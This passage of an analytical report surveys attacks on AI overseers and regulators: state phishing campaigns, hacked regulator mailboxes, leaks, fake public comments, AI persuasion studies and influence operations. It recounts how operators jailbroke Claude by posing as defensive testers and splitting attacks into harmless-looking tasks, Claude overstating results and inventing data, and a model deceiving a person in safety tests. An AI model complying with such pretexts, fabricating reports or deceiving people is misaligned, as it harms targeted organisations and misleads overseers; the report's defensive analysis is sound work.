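The second campaign, in July and August 2025, targeted specialists in trade, economic policy and US-China relations. Proofpoint's *Going Underground* attributes it to a group called TA415. In July the group invited targets to a closed-door briefing supposedly held by the US-China Business Council. It then posed as John Moolenaar, chair of the House committee on strategic competition with the Chinese Communist Party, and asked for comments on draft legislation to impose sanctions on China. The messages came from free webmail accounts whose addresses contained Moolenaar's name and an imitation of the House's web address.

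These emails typically linked to password-protected files on public cloud storage. Opening the contents started a hidden program, while the victim saw only a damaged document. The program collected information about the computer and the contents of several folders. It could also give the group lasting remote access through a legitimate software service instead of conventional malware. Traffic to a service that many organisations already use is hard to distinguish from normal activity.

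Proofpoint has much better evidence about who is behind TA415 than about who is behind TA419. The US government indicted members of TA415 in 2020 and described the group as a private contractor in Chengdu, China. Some of those members had reportedly claimed links to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian foreign intelligence service. Proofpoint attributed the 2025 emails to TA415 with high confidence because they shared servers and methods with the group's earlier operations and their targets matched Chinese state interests.

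### What changed between 2024 and 2026

| Group | Pretext | Targets | Main route in | Known outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SweetSpecter, May 2024 | ChatGPT user asking for support | OpenAI staff | Malware in an attachment | OpenAI blocked the emails to corporate accounts |
| TA415, July–August 2025 | Committee chair asking for comments on a sanctions bill | Trade and China specialists in government, think tanks and universities | Linked file that opened remote access | Proofpoint reported no named victims |
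| TA419, February and July 2026 | Lab employee, former official or economist asking for expert advice | AI policy experts | Relayed sign-in to a cloud account | Proofpoint reported no named victims |

The pretexts became more closely tied to the target's own expertise. An OpenAI researcher can ignore a customer's support request or pass it to another department, but a sanctions expert will find it harder to ignore a request for comments on a sanctions bill, because influencing such bills is part of the job. Being asked to comment on a bill or join a committee is also flattering. TA415 and TA419 also used the names of real people whose standing the recipients could look up, whereas SweetSpecter posed as a customer whose name added no credibility.

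The best evidence of TA419's motive is the change in where its targets worked. Someone who wants model weights has little reason to break into the mailbox of a think-tank analyst, who may hear about policy early but has no weights. The February email is a partial exception, because an analyst who believed they were talking to Anthropic might have passed on something about the company. Stan reports that Proofpoint took the short list of targets as a sign of interest in how the United States makes policy rather than in stealing technology. The list's length can't show that, because the 2024 emails also went to fewer than ten people and Axios connected those with trade secrets. TA419 seems to have been spying to gather information, and there is no sign that it tried to change anyone's decision.

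In September 2024, TA415 was targeting aerospace, chemical, insurance and manufacturing organisations. By July 2025 it was writing to experts on economic policy, during negotiations between the US and China. Proofpoint considers the timing noteworthy and thinks one of the group's main aims was to learn where economic relations were heading. If contractors like TA415 follow their clients' priorities, people who oversee AI can expect to be targeted more when a major AI rule or agreement is being negotiated.

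The attacks moved from the victim's computer to the victim's account. SweetSpecter's malware had to get through a mail filter and then run on a machine that security software might be monitoring. TA415 still needed the victim to open a file, but relied on legitimate services afterwards. An attacker who relays a sign-in doesn't have to install anything on the computer, so a scan of the expert's laptop may find nothing wrong. The traces are in Microsoft's sign-in records, and a small think tank may have nobody who checks them.

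Three campaigns by three different groups are not enough to establish a trend. TA419 was already stealing logins in April 2025, before TA415 sent the emails about sanctions, so some of the differences may just reflect each group's habits. If Stan is right about TA419's later messages, attackers are also still using malware. The patient approach is not specific to Chinese groups either. Google reported that a Russian state-sponsored group posed as the US State Department to target prominent academics from at least April to early June 2025, and remarked on the group's patience and persistence. The group also exploited legitimate sign-in features, which Google described as difficult to defend against.

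### Intrusions carried out mostly by AI

Neither Otto nor Mascellino mentions any use of AI by TA419. SweetSpecter's operators used AI only as an assistant. They asked ChatGPT about known software flaws, for help with debugging, and what subjects would interest government employees. OpenAI concluded that everything they learned was available from public sources.

By September 2025, AI was doing most of the work in at least one espionage campaign. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and considers it Chinese state-sponsored. The company confirmed that a few of the attacks succeeded.

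Human operators chose the targets. Claude then mapped each target's systems, looked for weaknesses, wrote and tested code to exploit them, collected credentials and worked out what each one gave access to. It also searched the stolen data and sorted it by intelligence value. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of this tactical work by itself. At its busiest, it made several requests per second, far faster than people could work.

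The operators stepped in at a few decision points: before an attack began, before Claude used stolen credentials to move further into a network, and before it took data out. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and the person spent five to twenty minutes.

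The operators first had to deceive Claude. They claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and told it that it was helping with defensive tests. They also divided the attack into small technical tasks that each looked harmless. Anthropic compares this to social engineering. The deception worked long enough for them to launch the campaign, but the sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection. The company then spent ten days investigating, banned the accounts and notified the affected organisations.

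The main lesson for overseers is that an attacker no longer needs many skilled people for the technical stages or for reading the stolen material. An adviser's mailbox may contain ten years of messages, of which a few dozen matter, and finding those used to take an analyst who knew the subject. But GTG-1002 broke in by exploiting software, and Anthropic did not report that Claude wrote to anyone at the targets. The campaign therefore doesn't show that AI can run an approach like TA419's, in which a believable correspondence comes before the theft.

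Anthropic reported that Claude's output to the attackers often overstated its findings and sometimes contained invented data. It included credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as a major discovery. The operators had to check everything, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Anthropic could see only how the group used Claude, but it thought other advanced models were probably being misused in similar ways.

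This limit held only partly in later cases. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 stole credentials with no spy agency behind them, and Mythos 5 tried to deceive a real person during the UK AI Security Institute's tests, which Claude was not reported to have done in 2025. Neither case shows that newer models have stopped making things up, but agents can evidently do damage despite such mistakes.

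Criminals can also rent this kind of automation. In September 2026, Microsoft and several industry partners disrupted EvilTokens, a popular phishing service that used AI throughout its attacks (Kapko, 2026, *Microsoft and partners disrupt EvilTokens, a comprehensive cybercrime service for financial fraud*). Its customers stole tokens to take over accounts and commit business email fraud. They wanted money, so they were unlikely to target AI overseers first, but a service like this lets people who could not have built the tools themselves steal tokens with AI.

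Invented results from AI agents still hold some attackers back more than others, depending on what they want. A made-up password fails the first time anyone tries it, but a made-up summary of what a regulator wrote to a colleague is much harder to catch, and a foreign ministry might act on it. A spy who wants to know where AI policy is heading therefore still has good reason to have a person read the original emails, even if an AI agent stole them.

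## What attackers do with access to an inspector's or regulator's accounts

Someone who gets into an overseer's account can read it quietly, leak selected parts of it, send messages in the owner's name, or use its contents to discredit or frighten people. Nobody has shown that TA419 got into any AI policy expert's mailbox. The documented cases come from older kinds of oversight, such as banking supervision and drug testing of athletes.

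### Reading quietly

In May and June 2023 a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 got into the mailboxes of American officials who deal with China, including Gina Raimondo, the Commerce Secretary, whose department controls exports of advanced AI chips. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government officials and private security experts, wrote the main official account, *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The review links the group to the Chinese government and describes the group's purpose as espionage.

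Storm-0558 broke into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US ambassador to China and a member of Congress. It had access to some of the mailboxes for at least six weeks. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department, which found 13 compromised accounts. Some of the accounts belonged to staff preparing the Secretary of State's trip to Beijing. Chinese officials could have learned from their emails what the Americans planned to raise.

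Storm-0558 had obtained a Microsoft signing key from 2016 and used it to forge login tokens. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's checks let the group use it to open government mailboxes too. The group did not trick the officials with a fake sign-in page and never had to sign in, so a passkey would not have helped. Nine months later, Microsoft still did not know how the group had obtained the key.

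The State Department noticed the intrusion because its security staff had written their own alert for unusual mailbox access. The alert relied on a log that Microsoft provided only with a more expensive licence. The Commerce Department learned of its own breach from Microsoft, a week after State had reported the problem. A think tank with an ordinary licence would also have depended on Microsoft to tell it. When Microsoft cancelled the key, Storm-0558 almost immediately tried to get back into the same mailboxes by phishing.

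An intruder spent much longer in email accounts at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises America's national banks. *Hackers spied on 100 U.S. bank regulators’ emails for over a year* (Murphy and Bleiberg, 2025) cites a draft letter to Congress according to which the intruder had access to about 150,000 emails from May 2023 until early 2025. The emails came from about 103 mailboxes, some belonging to senior deputy comptrollers. That is only about 70 emails per mailbox per month. Senior officials probably receive far more, so the intruder may have been selective or entered some mailboxes only briefly.

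The intruder used a service account, which is meant for software rather than a person, with administrator rights over other people's mail. Microsoft's security staff noticed the account's unusual behaviour on 11 February 2025, and the OCC shut it down the next day. In its first public notice, on 26 February, the OCC (2025) reported that a "limited number" of accounts were affected and that there was no sign of any effect on the financial sector. Six weeks later it told Congress that the emails included highly sensitive information about the financial condition of banks. Reading emails does not remove them, so a victim can take months to work out what an intruder has seen. Press reports that April still did not identify the intruder.

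*Banks limit information sharing with regulator after major breach* (Robertson, Bleiberg et al., 2025) reported that JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon had stopped sending information to the OCC electronically. Banks regularly give the OCC reports on their cyber defences and weaknesses, and they feared that a thief could use these reports to attack them. David Weber, a former OCC lawyer, sympathised with the banks but saw "a fundamental breakdown of the examination authority of the OCC". That may be too strong, since OCC examiners could still see the information on the banks' premises, and Citigroup, which was under a consent order from the OCC, had not cut back its sharing. But even an intruder who only reads a regulator's files can weaken oversight by making companies less willing to trust the regulator with sensitive information.

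Suppose a foreign intelligence service reads a METR evaluator's mailbox for a year without changing or sending anything. It finds notes on weaknesses in the systems that AI labs use to monitor their own agents, and some of the evidence that Anthropic had removed from METR's public assessment. When the labs find out, two of them stop sending test results to METR until it replaces its mail system, and METR has to finish its next report without those results. Under Anthropic's current arrangement, METR's team works on company laptops, which might limit such a loss by keeping more of the material out of METR's own mail.

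### Leaking selected parts

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) oversees the rules against performance-enhancing drugs in sport. In July 2016, a report commissioned by WADA described how the Russian state had subverted drug testing around the 2014 Winter Olympics, and sports federations then excluded about 111 Russian athletes from the 2016 Olympics in Rio de Janeiro. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Russian GRU Officers with International Hacking*, officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, began preparing to hack WADA within days of the report and the decisions that followed it. The department announced charges against seven officers in October 2018. No court has tested the department's allegations, but WADA separately confirmed that data was stolen.

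Prosecutors allege that the officers first sent phishing emails. When these did not produce the logins they needed, two officers flew to Rio, broke into Wi-Fi networks that anti-doping officials used, and obtained the login of an International Olympic Committee official. WADA's *Cyber Security Update* (2016) confirms that an intruder used stolen credentials several times between 25 August and 12 September to enter an account with data on the Rio athletes.

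The hackers then published athletes' therapeutic use exemptions, which allow an athlete to take a normally banned substance for a medical condition. An exemption is lawful, but a document linking a famous athlete to a banned drug can look like proof of cheating. The hackers posed as an activist group called "Fancy Bears' Hack Team" and contacted about 186 reporters to get more coverage. They eventually released private or medical information about roughly 250 athletes from almost 30 countries, some of it taken from other sports bodies.

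They also altered some of the documents, according to prosecutors, and WADA found that not all the published data matched its records. Such forgeries are hard to refute, because WADA might have had to publish an athlete's real medical record to prove that a document was false. Mixing a few altered documents with many real ones also makes the altered ones more believable.

The leak did uncover matters of public interest. The House of Commons Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Combatting doping in sport* (2018) explains that British MPs started looking into cycling because of the leaked exemptions of Bradley Wiggins, a British cyclist. The committee found acute failures in several athletics and cycling organisations, including not keeping proper records of the medicines given to athletes. But the leak did not clear Russia. The same report describes an analysis of earlier blood tests,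 in which athletes with at least one suspicious result had won more than 80% of Russia's medals. The hackers, who had chosen what to publish, got a British parliamentary committee to spend time on a British team.

An intruder could use the same tactic with an AI evaluator's draft report. In a hypothetical case, an evaluator writes in a draft that a new model sabotaged its task in 12 of 40 test runs, then discovers that a fault in the test caused nine of the 12 and corrects the figure to three. Before the final report comes out, an intruder publishes the old results without the notes about the fault. The evaluator can explain the correction but can't publish all the evidence for it, which includes confidential transcripts from the lab, and some readers suspect that the lab asked for the lower figure. Someone who wanted to hurry the model's release could instead leak an early draft from before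 the evaluator had found any sabotage.

### Speaking in the overseer's name

On 9 January 2024, hackers took over the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) account on the social network X. They announced, in the name of SEC chair Gary Gensler, that the commission had approved exchange-traded funds that hold bitcoin, which would let people invest in it through an ordinary stock exchange. Fortune (2025) reports that the price of bitcoin rose from about $46,730 to just under $48,000, then fell to around $45,200 after the SEC denied the announcement. That is a rise of nearly 3% followed by a fall of about 6%.

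The U.S. Department of Justice's *Alabama Man Sentenced in Hack of SEC X Account* reports that Eric Council Jr. used a false identity card to convince a phone shop employee that he was the person whose number was linked to the SEC's X account. The shop gave him a SIM card for that number, so he received the codes for resetting the account's password and passed them to his accomplices, and nobody had to deceive the SEC's own staff. Council admitted receiving about $50,000 for this kind of work. In May 2025 a judge sentenced him to 14 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit $50,000.

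Traders probably believed the post because they were expecting the decision. The SEC approved the funds the next day, so the post was wrong only about the timing, but it still moved the price. A regulator can correct a false post quickly, as Gensler did from his personal account, but people who have already traded may not get their money back.

A false private message may go undetected for longer than a public one, because nobody else sees it and can object. After the 2016 theft, WADA warned that some users of its database had received suspicious emails in the name of its deputy director general, Rob Koehler. The senders used the theft as a pretext, claiming that WADA's president wanted to talk to the recipients about the cyberattacks. WADA did not report that anyone had taken over Koehler's account, so the senders may only have copied his name. Messages sent from his real account, as part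 of an existing conversation, would have been harder to recognise as false.

In a hypothetical case, an intruder uses an evaluator's mailbox to tell a lab's release team that the last safety tests found nothing serious, although the tests have not finished. The lab releases the model that afternoon, and the evaluator notices the next morning. The lab can withdraw the model while the tests finish if it runs only on the lab's computers, but if the lab has published the model weights, other people already have copies and the lab cannot undo the release.

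### Discrediting and frightening people

Yuliya Stepanova was the main whistleblower for a WADA commission that exposed widespread doping in Russian athletics. On 13 August 2016 WADA (2016) confirmed that someone had stolen her password for its athlete database and entered her account. WADA had noticed the intrusion during routine monitoring and locked the account. Its investigation found no access to any other athlete's account at that time, which suggests that the intruder was specifically interested in her.

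Athletes use the database to report where they are, so that testers can find them without notice. It also contains phone numbers and addresses. Sports Illustrated (2016) reported that Stepanova and her husband, Vitaly, had moved as a precaution. "If something happens to us, you should know it's not an accident," she told reporters. In its statement, WADA did not name the intruder or claim that the intruder had looked for her address. The family still had reason to move, because they could not know what the intruder had seen or who else now had the information.

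Lesser-known sources can be in more danger, because they may have counted on staying anonymous. In July 2017 the world athletics federation, then called the IAAF, apologised after hackers published data stolen from it (IAAF, 2017). Its president, Sebastian Coe, condemned the release of information on informants and ongoing investigations because it put the people involved at risk. Fear of exposure may lead informants to stop talking to investigators and deter others from coming forward.

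According to the U.S. Department of Justice's indictment, the hackers' aims also included retaliating against Russia's detractors and turning public opinion in Russia's favour. Anti-doping officials were obvious targets because they had exposed Russia. If the hackers could persuade the public that WADA protected Western athletes who took banned drugs, the agency's findings about Russian athletes would look biased even if they were all true.

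Suppose a lab employee has told an outside evaluator in confidence that the lab left some bad results out of its safety report. An intruder finds the employee's name in the evaluator's email and anonymously sends the employee a photograph of their own front door. The employee stops answering the evaluator, who doesn't know why. The evaluator can't confirm the allegation without the employee's help, so the evaluator's final report omits it.

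### The attempt on chemical weapons inspectors

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, monitors compliance with the international ban on chemical weapons. On 13 April 2018, Dutch military intelligence, with British help, stopped a team from Russia's GRU that was trying to hack the OPCW (Dutch Ministry of Defence, *Russian cyber operation disrupted*). Four officers had set up specialised equipment near its offices and were preparing to break into its networks, according to ASDNews' *Netherlands Defence Intelligence and Security Service disrupts Russian cyber operation targeting OPCW* (2018).

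American prosecutors allege that the equipment was for attacking Wi-Fi and that the officers had put it in the boot of a hired car parked next to the OPCW. They also allege that the four planned to go on to a Swiss laboratory in Spiez that worked for the OPCW. The laboratory was analysing chemical agents, including the one that British authorities had connected to the poisoning of a former GRU officer in Britain. On this account, the team was targeting both the inspectors and the scientists whose results the inspectors would use.

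Two of the four officers also face charges over the anti-doping operation. Data from the captured equipment showed that someone had used it at a Lausanne hotel during a 2016 anti-doping conference, on the dates when hackers got into a Canadian official's laptop there. If the allegations are correct, the GRU used some of the same people and equipment against two different kinds of inspector. AI evaluators also travel to conferences and work from hotels, and a state that already has such a team could use it against them.

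Because the Dutch stopped the officers before they got in, nobody can be sure how they meant to use the access. A European Union statement, published in WiredGov's *Targeting of the offices of the OPCW in The Hague*, called the operation an attempt to undermine the OPCW's integrity. A leak of altered documents, as in the WADA case, would fit that. But Russia would also have had good reason just to read the laboratory's results early and prepare a reply.

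### How well the comparison fits AI evaluators

AI evaluators hold companies' secrets, as the OCC does, which makes their accounts valuable to attackers. Their accounts are also valuable because their findings, like WADA's, can damage powerful organisations, and the public has to take those findings largely on trust.

A nonprofit evaluator such as METR would probably suffer more from a breach than the OCC did. Banks must submit to OCC supervision, so its examiners could still work on site after two banks restricted electronic sharing. METR depends largely on labs' consent, and a lab that wanted less scrutiny could use a breach to justify ending METR's access. The OCC also had a legal duty to report the intrusion to Congress, but a private evaluator has no such duty. Two countries' intelligence services helped protect the OPCW, and a nonprofit cannot count on that help.

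On the other hand, AI evaluators may find forged documents easier to disprove. A lab can keep its own records of the tests, and another evaluator with access to the model can often repeat them. Neither has to reveal anyone's medical history. But the lab's denial may not convince many people if the forgery makes its model look dangerous. A false post from an evaluator's hacked social media account would also move markets less than one from the SEC's, at least while some of the largest AI companies are not publicly traded. Anthropic's planned share sale would give criminals a more direct way to profit from a false safety warning.

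None of the hacked or targeted bodies is known to have changed a decision because of these operations. The SEC approved the bitcoin funds a day after the false post. Sports bodies had already excluded the Russian athletes from the Rio Olympics when the hackers entered the account with the Rio data. The GRU team in The Hague never got into the OPCW's network. No public evidence shows that the intrusions into the Commerce Department and the OCC altered any rule or bank examination.

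This is weaker reassurance than it seems, because these are only the operations that someone noticed. A regulator misled by an intruder might appear to have changed their mind for ordinary reasons. A spy can also make a decision less effective without changing it. For example, a government that reads a draft export rule early can tell its companies to buy the affected chips before the rule takes effect.

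The clearest change in an overseer's behaviour was the British MPs' inquiry into cycling, which the hackers led to without hacking the MPs themselves. A leaked AI evaluation could similarly lead a legislature to investigate one lab instead of another, even if the evaluator stood by its original findings.

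## Persuasion, publicity and pressure aimed at regulators, boards and critics

Most people who try to change an overseer's mind do so without breaking into anything. They write letters, publish research, buy advertisements or go to court, and regulation depends on much of this activity. Four questions help to separate manipulation from legitimate advocacy:

- Is the source hidden?
- Is the content false?
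- Does the approach exploit a personal weakness, such as debt, grief or a secret?
- Is there a threat?

If a chip maker tells a regulator under its own name, with accurate figures, that an export rule will cost it sales, the answer to all four questions is no. If it secretly pays a professor to make the same argument, it hides the source, and the regulator will probably give the argument more weight than it deserves.

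"Threat" here means harm that someone has no right to inflict, such as violence or the release of medical records. The term excludes voters threatening to remove a politician and employees threatening to resign, because they have a right to do so. Lawsuits are harder to classify because anyone has the right to sue, but some people sue mainly to frighten or exhaust an opponent.

A yes to one of the four questions isn't enough to show manipulation. For example, a lab employee who anonymously sends a regulator accurate test results is hiding the source, but probably for fear of losing their job. Pressure can also do harm when all four answers are no, since open and lawful pressure can still defeat an overseer.

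### What experiments show about AI changing minds

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a model instructed to persuade them, and then rated the statement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the average setup moved opinions by 9.4 points more than in a control group. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than through a 200-word message it had written.

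Information about the participant added only 0.43 points on average. Personalisation helped phishing emails far more, so personal details seem more useful for getting a stranger's attention than for changing their opinion.

The number of factual claims mattered more. Models told to use facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, against 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. They also became less accurate. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But another model was no more persuasive when the researchers told it to use made-up information.

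Persuasive AI also doesn't require a leading lab's model. The researchers trained a program to choose the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies. This raised the persuasive effect of a small model that anyone can download from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with an older version of GPT-4o. An AI company can ban covert persuaders from its service, but they could use a model like this instead.

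Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared newer models with skilled human persuaders. They ran four preregistered experiments, publishing their plans before collecting data. The experiments included 18,978 conversations aimed at persuading 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them former world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

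| Persuader | Change in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Forty-three of the debaters returned for about eight hours of coaching, where they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. They improved by one point, which may have been chance, and the AI still beat them by 4.1 points. They matched the AI only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a person. It then made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, which suggests that its advantage came from the amount of information it could supply. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants could hardly tell when their partner was making things up.

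The AI was also better than professional fundraisers at getting people to donate. In the last experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, the fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence.

Most of the change in opinion faded. In the 2025 study, 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 study, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and by then the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A brief effect may be enough if a committee votes the next day. Someone who wanted to influence an adviser throughout a year of negotiations would probably have to keep the conversation going.

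### Whether the results carry over to specialists

The people in these experiments were online survey participants, and none had to make an official decision. Knowing more about the issue gave them some protection. In the 2026 study, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. But someone who knows more about a policy than three-quarters of survey participants may still know far less than the official in charge of it.

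A study of doctors provides some evidence about how AI advice affects specialists working in their own field. Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, asked 457 American hospital clinicians to diagnose patients from written cases. The clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI. When they saw predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points, and explanations of the predictions did not significantly help. The experiment shows that professional training is not enough to protect people from bad advice, though it measured trust in a tool more than persuasion, because the model did not argue for its opinion.

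Overseers usually have more time than the clinicians did, and they have colleagues to consult. They can also check facts, but at five minutes per claim, checking the 37 claims in one AI conversation would take about three hours. Hackenburg and colleagues also compared the AI only with strangers, and it might not do as well against a colleague whom an overseer already trusts. AI is probably less persuasive to specialists than to the public, and most likely to persuade specialists when they are undecided and short of time.

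Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that an AI system with harmful goals could try to persuade the people auditing it. They did not test this, but their AI persuaders did well in the kind of conversation an evaluator has when asking a model to explain its suspicious behaviour.

The four questions apply to how someone uses AI, and using it is not manipulation in itself. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine. Someone who withheld this from a regulator would be hiding the source, and might also be making many false claims. A lobbyist who used AI to prepare accurate arguments and signed them would do neither.

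### Fabricated public comments

American regulators usually have to invite public comments before they adopt a rule. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake.

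Both sides of the debate had fake comments submitted in their favour. A campaign funded by the broadband industry paid $4.2 million for more than 8.5 million comments in favour of repealing net neutrality rules, or about 50 cents each. Marketing firms were supposed to find people willing to comment, often in return for prizes or gift cards, but mostly copied names and addresses from elsewhere. A 19-year-old college student sent another 7.7 million comments supporting net neutrality under invented names. The attorney general did not find that the broadband companies knew about the fraud. Three of the marketing firms agreed to pay more than $4 million in penalties.

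The sources were hidden and the signatures were false, so this was manipulation whatever the merits of net neutrality. It probably made little difference to the outcome, because the FCC's chair already supported repeal. The commission voted for repeal 3–2 in December 2017. But the fake comments made it much harder to tell from the comments as a whole what the public thought.

Fake public comments can be produced without a language model, but copied text is easy to spot. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used an early language model to write 1,001 different comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme, which insures people on low incomes. They made up more than half of all the comments the federal government received on the proposal. Volunteers did no better than chance at telling them from comments written by people. Weiss then told the government and withdrew them. A thousand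 comments would have been a tiny share of the FCC's 22 million, but proposals about AI testing or reporting may attract only a few hundred.

A more recent case came closer to affecting a decision. In June 2025 the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for 17 million people in Southern California, considered rules to phase out gas-powered appliances. A Los Angeles Times investigation, republished by Government Technology, used public records to trace more than 20,000 opposing comments to CiviClick, which calls itself "the first and best AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, took credit for the campaign. The board rejected the rules 7 to 5. A spokesperson for the regulator told Canary Media that the number of comments was unusually high.

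The main question is whether the people named on the comments had agreed to send them. Campaign groups on all sides have long offered supporters ready-made letters, and a supporter who sends one is expressing a real opinion. AI can make thousands of such letters look as if people wrote them separately, which may mislead a board about how strongly the senders feel. Sending letters in people's names without their agreement is fraud. The regulator's staff contacted a small sample of the people named on the comments, and at least three replied that they had not written. In March 2026, state lawmakers asked California's attorney general and four district attorneys to investigate, according to *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) by the Sierra Club, an environmental group that wanted the rules to pass.

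Planning Magazine concludes that the emails swayed the board, while Government Technology's article says only that they may have. The more cautious version fits the evidence better, because board members also had ordinary reasons to vote no, such as the cost of new appliances. But the vote was close enough that the rules would have passed if two of the seven opponents had voted the other way.

### Covert influence operations

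Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine cases in which people used Claude for influence operations. The cases came from Russia, Iran, Turkey, the Gulf, South Asia, Africa and Europe. They dealt mostly with elections, wars and domestic politics, and none was aimed at AI policy.

The case that most resembles an attack on overseers is an operation that Anthropic links with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The operator used Claude to profile 18 members of the European Parliament, and compiled files on United Nations (UN) experts who had criticised the UAE's conduct in Sudan. The operator also ran about 300 fake social media accounts and set up a front organisation that copied the identity of a real Swiss one. Claude wrote testimony for two people to give to the UN Human Rights Council, with instructions that neither speech mention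 the UAE.

Here the source was clearly hidden. The files could also have helped to discredit or pressure the UN experts, but Anthropic could not confirm that the files or the testimony reached their intended audiences. The same methods could be used against AI oversight. Members of the European Parliament vote on AI law, and a parliamentary hearing on AI could take evidence from a civil society group that a company or government had invented.

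In another operation, people whom Anthropic connects to an exiled Iranian opposition group had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and copy his style. They then used it to hold live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently didn't know they weren't talking to him. Persuasion experiments with strangers cannot show how well this works, because someone who receives a message from a friend starts with more trust. Many AI researchers have published enough for a model to imitate their writing.

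Some of the operators worked for hire. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to a French advertising agency, which changed its political line from one audience to another. Someone who wanted to attack an AI regulator could presumably hire a similar agency. The sites published at least 8,913 articles, but few real people seem to have responded to them. Most of the operations in Anthropic's report attracted little or no genuine interest, except where state radio or television carried the material.

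OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes covert operations by two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. The first group posed as ordinary Americans in posts that said AI data centres were raising household electricity bills and linked to genuine news stories. OpenAI thinks the group's operators worked for a private Chinese company with provincial governments as clients. The second group produced cartoons and comments against American tariffs and technology policy. OpenAI connected it to a network of X accounts that falsely claimed someone had stolen ChatGPT users' data.

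Both groups hid who they were. One spread a made-up story about data theft, while the other raised a worry many Americans sincerely have about what data centres do to their bills. Neither group approached a regulator or legislator, so they could have affected policy only through public opinion. OpenAI found no sign that the posts had spread beyond the operation's own accounts, and Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026) reported that the campaigns did not appear to have been effective.

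OpenAI has an interest in this debate because it needs data centres and was a target of the campaign. Its findings may have influenced the debate more than the posts did. Nickel, Khorram and Wendler (2026), in *OpenAI says China launched influence campaign to shape US attitudes*, expected the findings to strengthen claims by Republicans and supporters of AI that foreigners were meddling in the dispute over data centres. Residents who object to a data centre can now expect to hear that their objection is Chinese propaganda, although OpenAI's report describes the debate as legitimate.

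### Five days at OpenAI

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit board removed Sam Altman as chief executive. The main reason they gave in their statement was that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. By Monday, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered jobs to Altman and any employees who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. The signers included Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted to remove him. Late on Tuesday the company announced that Altman would return. Of the four directors, only Adam D'Angelo stayed on the board.

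Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in a 2024 podcast that Altman had withheld information from the board for years, given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and not told it in advance about the release of ChatGPT. She also said that employees had feared retaliation if they did not support him, and had come to believe that the company would collapse without him.

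OpenAI's new directors commissioned a review from the law firm WilmerHale. In March 2024 the company reported the review's findings that Altman's removal followed a breakdown in trust and did not result from concerns about product safety or the pace of development, and that his conduct had not required it. Bret Taylor, who chaired the new board, said he was disappointed that Toner kept returning to the subject. The employees' letter accused the old board of being unable to oversee OpenAI. Many of the signatories stood to gain from a planned sale of shares, though this does not mean they were insincere.

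The pressure during those five days was mostly open. Employees signed their names and had the right to resign, and Microsoft made its offer publicly. If Toner's account is right, the manipulation came earlier, when the directors were making decisions based on false information. WilmerHale's conclusions, as OpenAI reported them, do not establish whether each allegation was true.

The directors had clear legal authority to remove Altman, but they could not run the company without its staff. They had given the public very little evidence for their decision, so employees had little reason to take their side. Overseers at other labs could face the same problem if they stop a release that employees and investors want.

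### Election spending and subpoenas

Legislators who sponsor AI bills can face well-funded opponents at the next election. Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. It is a super PAC, a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. The group argues that separate state laws on AI would slow American innovation and help China.

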